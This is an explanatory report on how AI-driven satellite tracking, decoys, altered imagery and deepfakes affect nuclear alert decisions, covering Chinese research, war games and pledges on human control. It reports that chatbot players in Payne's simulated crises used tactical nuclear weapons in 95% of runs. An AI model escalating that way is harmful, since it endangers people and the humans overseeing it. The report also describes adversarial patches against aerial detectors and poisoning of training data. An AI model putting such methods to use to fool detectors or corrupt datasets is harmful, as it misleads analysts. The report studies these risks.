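A state can react to surveillance in peacetime, even without seeing an alert. Suppose it owns 100 mobile launchers and wants 20 to survive a surprise attack. It assumes the attack would destroy every launcher at its base, so the 20 survivors must come from those already outside.

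launchers needed outside = 20 ÷ (1 − share it thinks the rival would find and destroy)

| Share of dispersed launchers it expects to lose | Launchers it needs outside |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 75% | 80 |
| 90% | 200, twice as many as it owns |

The state bases this calculation on the losses it expects, not on the rival's real tracking ability. If it expects to lose 75% of its dispersed launchers, it sends out 80 instead of 20, even if the rival's software can't find any of them. The rival's anomaly detectors then correctly flag four times the usual number of launchers outside their bases, and its analysts have to explain the increase.

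At 90%, dispersal alone no longer provides the 20 survivors. The state can build more weapons, put more of them in submarines, or hide its launchers better. Two other measures take effect sooner and are more dangerous in a crisis.

One response is to let field commanders launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions, in case an attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications. More people could then start a nuclear war, possibly because of a mistaken local report. China appears to keep the launch decision with its top leadership. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a study predicting that nuclear orders will go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. This would shorten the chain of command without giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch.

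The watched side's other option is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. A launcher that has already fired no longer needs to hide. But a state that relies on hidden launchers can wait to see whether an alarm is real, because some of them will survive an attack. Under launch on warning, it has only minutes to decide, and a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed could lead it to start a nuclear war.

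The searching state would find it hard to calm these fears. It could publish its software's failures, but that would show the rival how to hide, and the rival might think the admission was a trick. American plans also give rivals some grounds for concern. The New Republic traces the term "left of launch", which means acting against missiles before they are launched, to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the US Army and Navy called for such methods in missile defence. The article argues that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict launches, but it does not show that those systems can find Russian or Chinese launchers.

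### Can satellites follow a mobile launcher?

Specialists disagree about how well founded the fear is. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that advances in sensors and weapon accuracy are making nuclear forces more vulnerable, and Paul Bracken has made a similar case about AI and mobile missiles. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson put more weight on the practical limits of hunting for such missiles. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions.

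| Question | Assumption that exposes launchers | Assumption that protects them |
|---|---|---|
| How often do satellites look? | Every few minutes | A few times a day |
| What hides the launcher? | Little, because radar works at night and through cloud | Tunnels, forests and disguise |
| Where can it go? | Along a few known roads | Onto many roads, or off them |
| Can a weapon reach it in time? | Yes, with new targeting data in flight | No, because the aim point is fixed early |

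According to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, a survey in the Journal of Strategic Studies, the satellite company Planet has 21 satellites that photograph a given place about six times a day on average. If the passes were evenly spaced, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres between two of them. Planet intends to raise the rate to as many as 30 times a day, which would cut the distance to 32 kilometres. The launcher could still be anywhere within a circle of about 3,200 square kilometres.

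Those satellites take ordinary photographs, and darkness or cloud prevents this about 70% of the time over land, on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather for 2021 at four American submarine and bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. To destroy a whole force by surprise, an attacker would need to know where all of it was at the same time, so Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even continuous photography should not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

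Radar is more of a threat because it does not have these limits. One type detects moving vehicles by the slight change their motion causes in the frequency of the echo. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites designed to track mobile launchers. It would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles only 40 to 67% of the time. A launcher that stopped would disappear from that kind of radar, and the satellites would have to find it again among parked trucks.

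Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 design. But each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit, so covering roughly the same area as one large satellite would take a hundred of them, which would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion to build. The price per square kilometre has therefore fallen much less than the price per satellite. The larger gain is that a hundred satellites pass overhead far more often than one. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

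Software would then have to distinguish the launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies a million other vehicles per launcher, which is plausible when searching an entire large country. If a satellite had seen the launcher leave its base and the search covered only 10,000 vehicles, the same program would produce about one false target. The case that launchers are vulnerable is therefore much stronger if the searcher tracks them continuously than if it has to find them again.

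An attacker also needs a weapon that arrives before the launcher has moved on. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes, and the United States does not send new targeting data to its nuclear missiles in flight, partly because it fears an enemy could interfere. It could instead cover the whole area the launcher could have reached with warheads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or drive off-road. Attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen. The United States has close to 1,800 deployed, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

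On these figures, the sceptics have the better case about a large country whose launchers are already out and moving. The argument for vulnerability is more persuasive for a small country with few roads, or for launchers that have not yet left their base. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state which can detect preparations to move might see a last chance to strike while the launchers are still together, even if it could never follow them afterwards. Detecting those preparations requires good images of a known base, which satellites can already provide.

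A state may not practise all its methods of concealment in peacetime, so its rival cannot know how well the tracking would work in war. The rival could learn from its failures in a long conventional war, but it probably wouldn't get that chance in the days before a nuclear attack. Fetter and Sankaran expect a capable state to be able to counter the tracking, but they doubt that its leaders would necessarily feel safe without building more weapons.

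### What Chinese researchers write

Chinese researchers have discussed the problem since at least 2018, when Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy published a report that Saalman summarises. It argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it couldn't find every missile. The report said that American work on tracking mobile launchers was worrying China and Russia. It predicted that decision-makers would come under more pressure to strike first, and described a dilemma between attacking too early and losing the war.

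The same report also made the opposite argument, that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear rivals distrust one another and struggle to guess each other's intentions. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Chinese writing on the subject therefore covers possible benefits as well as fears.

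Some of the fear concerns conventional weapons. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a scholar at China's National Defense University wrote in 2018 that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A rival might be more willing to use such weapons than nuclear ones, and a launcher crew under attack could not tell whether the attacker was targeting only its missile or the whole nuclear force. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the nuclear policy specialist James Acton says that if AI helped the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

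The New York Times published a review of Chinese studies on 23 November 2026. It cites two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less", in La Nouvelle Tribune's French version. udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review, calls this a hypothetical scenario. Nobody has shown that the United States can decide so quickly or intends to.

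A faster decision would make launchers somewhat easier to hit. Suppose a satellite sees a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, and a missile needs 30 minutes to reach it. If leaders take 15 minutes to decide, the launcher has 45 minutes to move and could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If they take 90 seconds, the circle shrinks to about 1,400 square kilometres. That is still far too large for a single warhead, because most of the remaining delay is the missile's flight.

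A state under attack has only until the incoming warheads arrive to decide how to respond. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an American president who waited for radar to confirm a Russian ballistic missile attack would have about 14 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before they were hit. The president would have about two minutes if the attack used hypersonic glide vehicles, which radar detects later because they fly lower. Software that analysed the evidence in 90 seconds could leave more of the 14 minutes for thinking. The Chinese scenario is frightening mainly if the United States has already decided to strike first and is waiting for a target. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears this kind of rapid attack on any weapon that leaves its hiding place or starts to move.

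Chinese researchers also worry that AI will be wrong. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that it could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. This worry is compatible with the fear of being tracked, because China could lose its launchers if American software works, and either side could respond to a false warning of attack if it fails.

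None of this writing establishes what Chinese leaders believe. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who has studied Chinese military publications in detail, told ChinaTalk that the publications can reveal what the armed forces research and teach their students, but leave gaps about actual war plans. She said that what decision-makers were thinking is fundamentally unknowable. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times that the risks carry considerable weight in China's strategic thinking. This is useful testimony from a well-placed scholar, but it is not an official statement.

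The writing is even weaker evidence that the tracking works, because Chinese academic analyses, as Saalman notes, draw on Western publications, particularly American ones. An American who takes Chinese experts' fears for their launchers as confirmation of American abilities may be reading an American claim repeated in Chinese. The same kind of circular reporting made one set of forged papers about uranium look like several sources.

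China's actions are easier to observe, though their causes are disputed. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Both actions are consistent with a worry about surviving a first strike. But udn dates the start of the nuclear expansion to about ten years ago, before much of the current alarm about AI, so AI cannot be the only reason for the expansion.

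China also shows signs of interest in launching on warning. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the abilities of its nuclear force. The Pentagon claims, according to the Arms Control Association, that China is making progress towards a force that could fire back before the first enemy warhead explodes, but the white paper does not confirm this. The Pentagon also says that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. Such practice would help with launch on warning, but also with an ordinary retaliatory strike. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* says that faster American decisions leave China to choose between launching on warning and risking its whole arsenal. The other summaries of the New York Times review do not mention this choice, so it may be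 Al Bayan's own interpretation.

### War games with human players

Researchers use war games to see how people might behave in the lead-up to a nuclear war. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game that its author played in Washington in autumn 2025, run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. China specialists and congressional and policy staff from both American parties played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who had to advise Xi Jinping.

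In the scenario, the United States announced a missile package for Taiwan in May 2026. China responded with large exercises, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to lead its own exercises with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese militia then fired on an American helicopter without killing anyone. As the situation became too complex for commanders to follow, the Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat.

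The author's team allowed the system but required a human order before it fired. A few days later, it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship without one, killing several people aboard. The Americans began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy and came close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. Every group that played kept the requirement for a human order, however dangerous the crisis became and whatever the organisers said about the system's reliability.

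That consistency is the main result about how people behave, and it suggests that officials would hesitate to let software fire by itself. The organisers scripted the malfunction, so it shows how a crisis could worsen after such a failure but not how likely the failure is. The players were also Americans imagining how Chinese generals would think, and they knew that nobody would die.

The game is only indirect evidence about intelligence findings, because its AI system controlled weapons and the players knew they were using it. Players who insist on approving each shot might still accept a machine's count of launchers without asking where it came from.

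Other games have used chatbots as players. In one set of experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three leading models fought 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to reading such results as forecasts of human behaviour. They argue that chatbot games produce data about chatbots, a limit Payne accepts, while war games are useful because they put human judgement under pressure.

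In *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers*, Rautenbach recommends experimental games, which organisers can repeat under controlled conditions. He cites research suggesting that players behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do, because their choices have consequences within the game. A repeated game could test the reaction model. One team would receive a false report of missing launchers, labelled as a machine finding in half of the sessions, and the other team would see only the alert measures that followed. After enough sessions, the organisers could estimate a and b for those players and learn whether the label made the first team wait for the radar image.

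## Decoys, altered images and fabricated reports

The errors described so far, such as missing a launcher under netting or mistaking a timber truck for one, were accidental. People can also cause errors on purpose by changing the scene a satellite photographs, the data the software uses, or the other reports that analysts and leaders read alongside a machine finding.

| What the deceiver changes | What this exploits | Who could do it | What could reveal it |
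|---|---|---|---|
| The scene, with decoys, camouflage or staged movements | Detectors rely on how objects look from above | The state that owns the launchers | A different kind of sensor, or a long watch on the same place |
| The data, by altering images or corrupting training sets | Analysts assume that a file shows what the satellite saw, and engineers assume that the labels are right | An intruder, an insider or a supplier | Another company's image, or a test on separately collected images |
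| The surrounding reports, with fabricated audio, video or satellite pictures | Analysts and leaders also follow the news and social media | Almost anyone | The original picture, or a call to the supposed source |

### Camouflage aimed at software

Netting and garages hide launchers from both people and software. Researchers have also tested printed patterns, called adversarial patches, that are meant to confuse only the software. A computer adjusts the pattern until a detector gives a low score to a vehicle with the pattern on or near it. A person looking at the same image would still see the vehicle.

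These patches work better in digital tests than outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first added patches to existing images of cars, then printed patches and photographed real cars with them from above. In the digital test, strips on the ground around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score by up to 86% on average. Outdoors, a sheet on the roof worked best, cutting the score by about 66 to 80%. A similar cut would lower a launcher's score from 0.9 to about 0.3 or less, far below a threshold of 0.7.

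That result is close to a best case for the attacker. Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, but a rival would rarely know that much about an intelligence agency's software. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. The roof sheet measured about one square metre, so it would cover only about 11 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, and most of the pattern would disappear.

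After an earlier field test, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called printed adversarial patches "entirely ineffective" in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from a drone at about 120 metres, and ran four versions of a standard detector on the footage. Glare and dust changed how the patches looked to the camera, and trees sometimes covered the Jeep. But the team tried only one method of designing patches, judged some results by eye, and used detectors that were neither state of the art nor trained for the site.

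These differing results are not surprising, because small changes in conditions can spoil a patch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) found that printed patches could work against a car detector, but that light, weather, season and distance affected them. It still called them "a realistic threat". *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) noted that several earlier studies had fooled aerial detectors only in digital images. Together, the tests show that a printed pattern can sometimes fool a detector at close range, but they are weak evidence that it could hide a launcher from a satellite.

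Hartnett and colleagues add that a patch is interesting only if it works better than cheap, low-tech methods. A net hides a launcher from both the software and an analyst, while a patch may make it more conspicuous to the analyst. The patch may still be useful because the analyst may never open an image in which the software has flagged nothing. In a known yard, however, hiding all six launchers would itself trigger a flag.

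### Decoys and staged movements

A state can protect its launchers by hiding them from foreign detection software, and it can also deploy decoys that the software mistakes for launchers. An attacker that cannot tell the decoys from real launchers has to destroy both or risk retaliation.

The same false positives can alarm warning analysts. Suppose a state owns 20 launchers and normally keeps five of them outside their bases. During a crisis, it puts 15 decoys in the field and moves the 15 launchers still at its bases into tunnels. A rival's software counts 20 launchers outside, and analysts may conclude that the whole force has dispersed. The rival may interpret this as preparation for an attack, although the state was trying to make itself harder to attack.

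A second photograph may not help, because a decoy that fooled the detector once can fool it again. Radar or heat sensors may show that the object has the wrong materials or no warm engine. Analysts can also watch whether it moves and whether the usual support vehicles visit it. Watching takes time, and the best decoys imitate some of these signs.

Staged movements are harder to expose because the launchers really have left. A state can also repeat such movements until its rival stops paying attention. Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise.

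In the earlier example, a program flagged 95% of nuclear preparations and 1% of harmless situations, so one flag raised the chance of preparations from 0.1% to 9%. If the rival stages so many movements that the program flags 20% of harmless situations, the likelihood ratio falls from 95 to 4.75, and a flag raises the chance only to about 0.5%. The program still catches as many real preparations as before, but analysts have good reason to ignore most of its warnings.

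### Altered images and training data

Woo and Lee's digital test also gives a rough idea of what someone could achieve by editing an image before the detector processes it. Dust, printing and weather would not affect such an edit. But Hartnett and colleagues doubt that an intruder inside a defender's network would bother, since they could do far more destructive things there.

In a more realistic case, one service collects the images and another processes them, and someone could alter the images on the way. Intelligence agencies that buy commercial imagery and analysis may rely on such chains. A satellite company can attach a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file afterwards. The signature does not help if someone altered the image before it was signed, so analysts would still want another company's picture of the same base.

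Tampering with training data happens long before a crisis. If someone mislabels or replaces enough examples, the finished detector may miss a certain type of launcher or mistake another vehicle for it. A small data set can give one bad example a lot of weight. The Missouri team turned 94 images of Chinese missile sites into nearly 900,000, so one wrongly labelled image among the 94 would have become more than 9,000 training examples. The network might still have worked, because the other 93 images would have been correct.

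A test set from the same supplier could contain the same false labels, and the detector would pass. Comparing the detector with a second model trained on the same corrupted set would not help, because both would have learned from the same false labels. Engineers have a better chance of noticing the problem if different people collect and label the test images. They also need to check the rare types of launcher separately, because a detector can miss one type every time and still have a good average score.

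### Who gains from a false alarm

Alerted forces are usually quicker to fire, so a state that fears an attack has little reason to want its rival on alert, but a state that wants to frighten its rival may accept that risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Polina Sinovets's argument that Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation campaign of October 2022 risked a war between Russia and NATO. A state could run such a campaign to make its rival back down, but the rival's leaders may prepare to fight instead.

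A third party that wants two rivals to alarm each other can most easily fabricate a public report, since it cannot order either side's launchers into the field and probably cannot reach their classified images. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, a video appeared to show Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian general, claiming that Pakistan had promised nuclear retaliation against Israel. According to Dawn, viewers noticed the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, only after the clip had gone viral. Pakistani officials then publicly explained their nuclear position.

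Whoever made the clip, it drew an official response from a nuclear-armed state without changing any satellite image. It could also have affected machine findings indirectly. If analysts had taken it seriously and ordered more pictures of Pakistani missile bases, they would have had more chances to see launchers outside. Indicator software that scans news reports might have raised its risk score because of a nuclear threat nobody had made.

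### Does AI favour hiding or finding?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may help deception as much as detection. A side hiding mobile launchers can use AI to plan movements, design decoys or produce false signals, for instance. If the searcher's data fit a decoy as well as a launcher, a better algorithm cannot tell them apart. Predictions that AI will expose mobile launchers tend to assume that only the searching side will use it.

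Decoys could protect mobile launchers by increasing the number of targets an attacker has to hit. By the estimate discussed earlier, an attacker might need a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, or 1,200 for 100 launchers. If the defender added 100 convincing decoys, the attacker would need 2,400, more than the United States has deployed. The decoys would not have to work perfectly, because even a few surviving launchers could retaliate.

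One reply is that a decoy fails if even one sensor shows how it differs from a real launcher. AI makes it easier to combine sensors, so it may help the searcher more as the number of sensors grows. This argument is persuasive for a single decoy that satellites can watch for days, but less so for a whole force during a crisis, when an attacker has to identify nearly every launcher at once.

The field tests also suggest that AI has not yet improved physical camouflage much, since printed patterns have worked poorly in glare and dust, and tunnels already protect launchers without AI. So far, AI has more clearly helped deceivers make pictures, voices and documents, which can mislead people but do not hide a missile from radar.

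Deception may make alert decisions worse, even if Geist is right that it can keep nuclear forces safe. A government that cannot find its rival's launchers is less likely to think it can destroy them all. But it is also less able to tell whether they have moved, and may raise its alert level as a precaution. The deceiving government, meanwhile, cannot be sure that its rival was fooled by the decoys, so it may send more launchers out anyway.

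### Fabricated reports in the conflict of May 2025

India began missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries announced a ceasefire on 10 May. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper (Wan, 2026), claims that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. Wan cites artificially generated stories of successful strikes and captured territory that mainstream outlets in both countries broadcast. The paper does not identify any military decision that these stories changed.

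The most alarming example is also the worst documented. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an opinion article, says that fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated widely after India struck the Nur Khan air base on 10 May. It does not name the commander, link to a recording or say who exposed the audio as fake. Without these details, the claim is too weak to show how a fake nuclear alert would affect a crisis.

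The evidence for the fake satellite images is much better. Pham (2025), writing for France 24, describes a picture of six craters at India's Jammu air base that a pro-Pakistan user posted on 11 May. A European Sentinel-2 satellite image of the base from the same day showed no craters. Independent analysts exposed the fake within about a day, since Swarajya's *Pakistan Circulating Doctored Satellite Imagery To Falsely Claim Strikes In Indian Airbases* (2025) reported their warning early on 12 May. Another altered image, supposedly showing a destroyed Indian air defence battery at Adampur, received over a million views.

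Pham also found a picture that exaggerated the real damage from an Indian strike on a hangar at Pakistan's Bholari air base. A user had run a genuine satellite image through AI to sharpen it. The result looked so clear that one commenter praised India's satellites, but the software had invented some of the detail, including the pattern of the roof, and removed a wall. An analyst who checked only whether the hangar was damaged would have confirmed the damage without detecting the alterations.

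Free Sentinel-2 images were enough to check for craters on a runway, but their sharpest pixels are 10 metres across, so they could not reliably show whether six launchers had left a yard. A government with its own satellites could check a claim that they had, while most journalists would need a sharper commercial image.

Corrections on social media were uneven. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of posts on X, found that one misleading picture of a crashed aircraft received a user-written correction within 10 minutes. A Pakistani government post containing video game footage had no correction for more than 20 hours. On 8 May, an altered video appeared in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two jets. One copy had reached about 825,000 views by 14 May, and neither of the two most popular copies received a correction.

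Older forms of deception were more common than AI. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2025) published 101 fact-checks that month, 69 of them about the conflict. About 64% of the 101 involved old or unrelated material, and 13 concerned AI. Old footage, including film of an air crash in Philadelphia, also helped spread a false claim that India had destroyed Karachi's port. At least 10 Indian news channels repeated the claim. The port's own account then reported heavy damage, but the port said the account had been hacked. Someone reading only public sources could have counted social media, television and the port authority as separate confirmations.

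Forgers also invented nuclear accidents. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025), a document dated 13 May, supposedly from Pakistan's government, reported a radiation leak, and a post on X linked it to the Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Hussain's *Fact-check* (2025) exposed the forgery the next day. According to Soch Fact Check, the radiation agency named in the document and its supposed director-general do not exist, and the email address given does not work. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* found a similar forgery about an Indian missile depot. The forged Pakistani document appeared after the ceasefire, so it could not have influenced the fighting, but it might have damaged the truce.

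At least one senior official repeated a fabrication. On 15 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo Fact Check found that the newspaper never published the article and that the supposed front page contained misspellings such as "Aur Force". Dar was celebrating Pakistan's performance rather than deciding on an alert, so the example shows only that a crude forgery can get past a minister and his staff.

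General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer, said that fabricated material also took up 15% of the armed forces' time during the operation, according to a report cited by Wan. There is no public evidence that it changed either country's nuclear alert level. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026) quotes India's army chief as saying that the two armies' operations directors did not discuss nuclear matters in their telephone talks. This is one side's account, and it does not cover what either government discussed in private.

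During the 2026 war with Iran, accounts posing as independent analysts shared fabricated satellite pictures, according to an AFP report in Dawn. AFP identified one fake through an invisible Google watermark, but this method works only when the forger uses a tool that adds one. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared before-and-after images that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar, and the post received over 950,000 views. DW exposed the fake by matching the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of a naval base in Bahrain.

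### Deepfakes and nuclear warning

In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) argues that deepfakes, which are convincing but false videos, images or recordings, could reach American leaders while they are deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Dumbacher, if sensors indicate an attack, officials may look for confirmation in secret and public sources, including social media and foreign news. The president may have only minutes to decide and does not need anyone else's agreement to order a launch.

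A fake video could not imitate the heat of a rocket motor or a radar track, so it would be unlikely to trigger a tactical warning by itself. It is more dangerous if it appears during a sensor error or a real missile test, because officials looking for an explanation might take it as confirmation of an attack. This combination should be rare, but someone could deliberately release a fake during an announced test or exercise.

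Dumbacher's argument is stronger for strategic warning, where a false report does not have to match missile-sensor data. In 2023 a deepfake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full-scale mobilisation. Mobilisation is an obvious indicator of war, and a false report of it takes time to disprove. Dumbacher also warns that an AI-supported intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about a mobilisation.

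Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, emphasises institutional safeguards more than digital ones. These safeguards are useful because an agency can treat a video as unconfirmed without proving it is fake. It can ask where the video came from, telephone the people involved and look for the troop movements that a real mobilisation would cause. Telephone checks need care, because the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* notes that people have already used voice cloning against senior officials.

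These safeguards work only if the material passes through the agency. Dumbacher points out that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. A leader may have watched a false video of missile launches before the first intelligence briefing, and may trust it more than analysts who say they cannot confirm it.

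## Rules and checks on intelligence used in nuclear decisions

Governments can set rules for the intelligence their agencies deliver, though they cannot control what a president sees on a phone. Most public pledges about AI and nuclear weapons concern the order to launch. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have found a machine-ordered launch easy to disavow but have not formally committed to renouncing it. A false report of missing launchers would reach leaders much earlier than any launch order, so it matters whether a pledge also covers the information behind the decision.

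### What the pledges cover

| Commitment | Decision to launch | Information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Only carrying out the president's decision | No |
| Strategic Command's statement to Congress, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in similar words to the 2022 paper |
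| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Only inside nuclear command systems |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | By implication | No |

In the 2022 paper they submitted to the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The promise still applies to AI because it covers all critical actions, whatever technology a government uses.

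It is less clear what "informing" requires. A decision on nuclear use shaped by a product that NGA labels as machine-generated would be hard to reconcile with human involvement in all critical actions. But the wording leaves room for a government to reply that humans were involved because engineers had chosen the detector's threshold, or that the product was not critical because other intelligence agreed with it.

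The same wording appeared in the original draft of a US State Department declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to Shanahan, the final version contains no reference to nuclear weapons. He describes the international consensus as an agreement in principle rather than in practice.

Biden and Xi's statement is narrower than the 2022 paper because it covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still allow a president to rely entirely on an analyst who relied entirely on software. Clubic, citing the New York Times, reports that no official talks on AI's role in nuclear decisions have followed.

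American law also concentrates on the final order. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 sets the policy that using AI must not weaken the need for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. The policy therefore applies only after the president has decided. Two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 would protect human accountability and judgment more generally as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them.

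In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of such systems. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. The resolution would cover software inside a missile-warning network, but probably not a program that an imagery agency uses to count trucks.

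None of these commitments clearly covers alert levels. Sending bombers to other airfields is not nuclear use, so a government could do it in response to an unchecked machine finding without breaking any of the commitments in the table.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main public evidence that they reached any agreement on military AI is a television interview that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day.

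Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

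The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That phrase could cover weapons but does not single them out, and the article presents it as something Xi called for, not something both men agreed to.

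Reports also appear to differ on whether the talks covered nuclear uses of AI, but both accounts can be true. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, writes, citing Bessent, that the leaders discussed nuclear weapons as well as AI, but lists the two as separate topics. udn, summarising the New York Times, reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons at their three-way summit. The published text of that summit, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

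The evidence therefore points to an oral understanding about military AI and a separate promise to talk about nuclear risks. Bessent's wording covers a nuclear launch by implication, because a launch is a major military action, but it does not cover a count of launchers. In the invented example of the miscounted base, everyone involved would have complied with the Shenzhen understanding, because a human defence secretary orders the bombers to disperse.

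### Checks that already reach intelligence software

NGA began a pilot programme in 2024 to accredit computer-vision models, and had approved two by May 2025. To accredit a model, testers run it on images whose contents they know and compare its errors with a standard. How much they learn depends on how many images they have for each condition. If a detector finds 180 of 200 launchers in a test, its true recall on similar images is probably between 85 and 94%. But if only ten of those launchers were in snow and it found seven, its recall in snow could plausibly be from 35 to 93%.

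Showing that false flags are rare takes even more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a program flags fewer than 1% of quiet days, testers need about 300 quiet days without a false flag. An agency that watches 50 sites can collect that many in six days, counting each site separately, but a six-day test in June would not show how often the program raises false flags in winter.

Accreditation covers a single model, but the false report of a departure in the invented example came from several programs and people in sequence. The detector's two near misses might have been within its permitted error rate. The problem began when another program treated a count of zero as proof that six launchers had left. Accreditation also goes out of date when engineers retrain the model or the rival introduces a new launcher.

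On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs US national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the new memorandum rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum on the subject, NSM-25, and the associated guidance.

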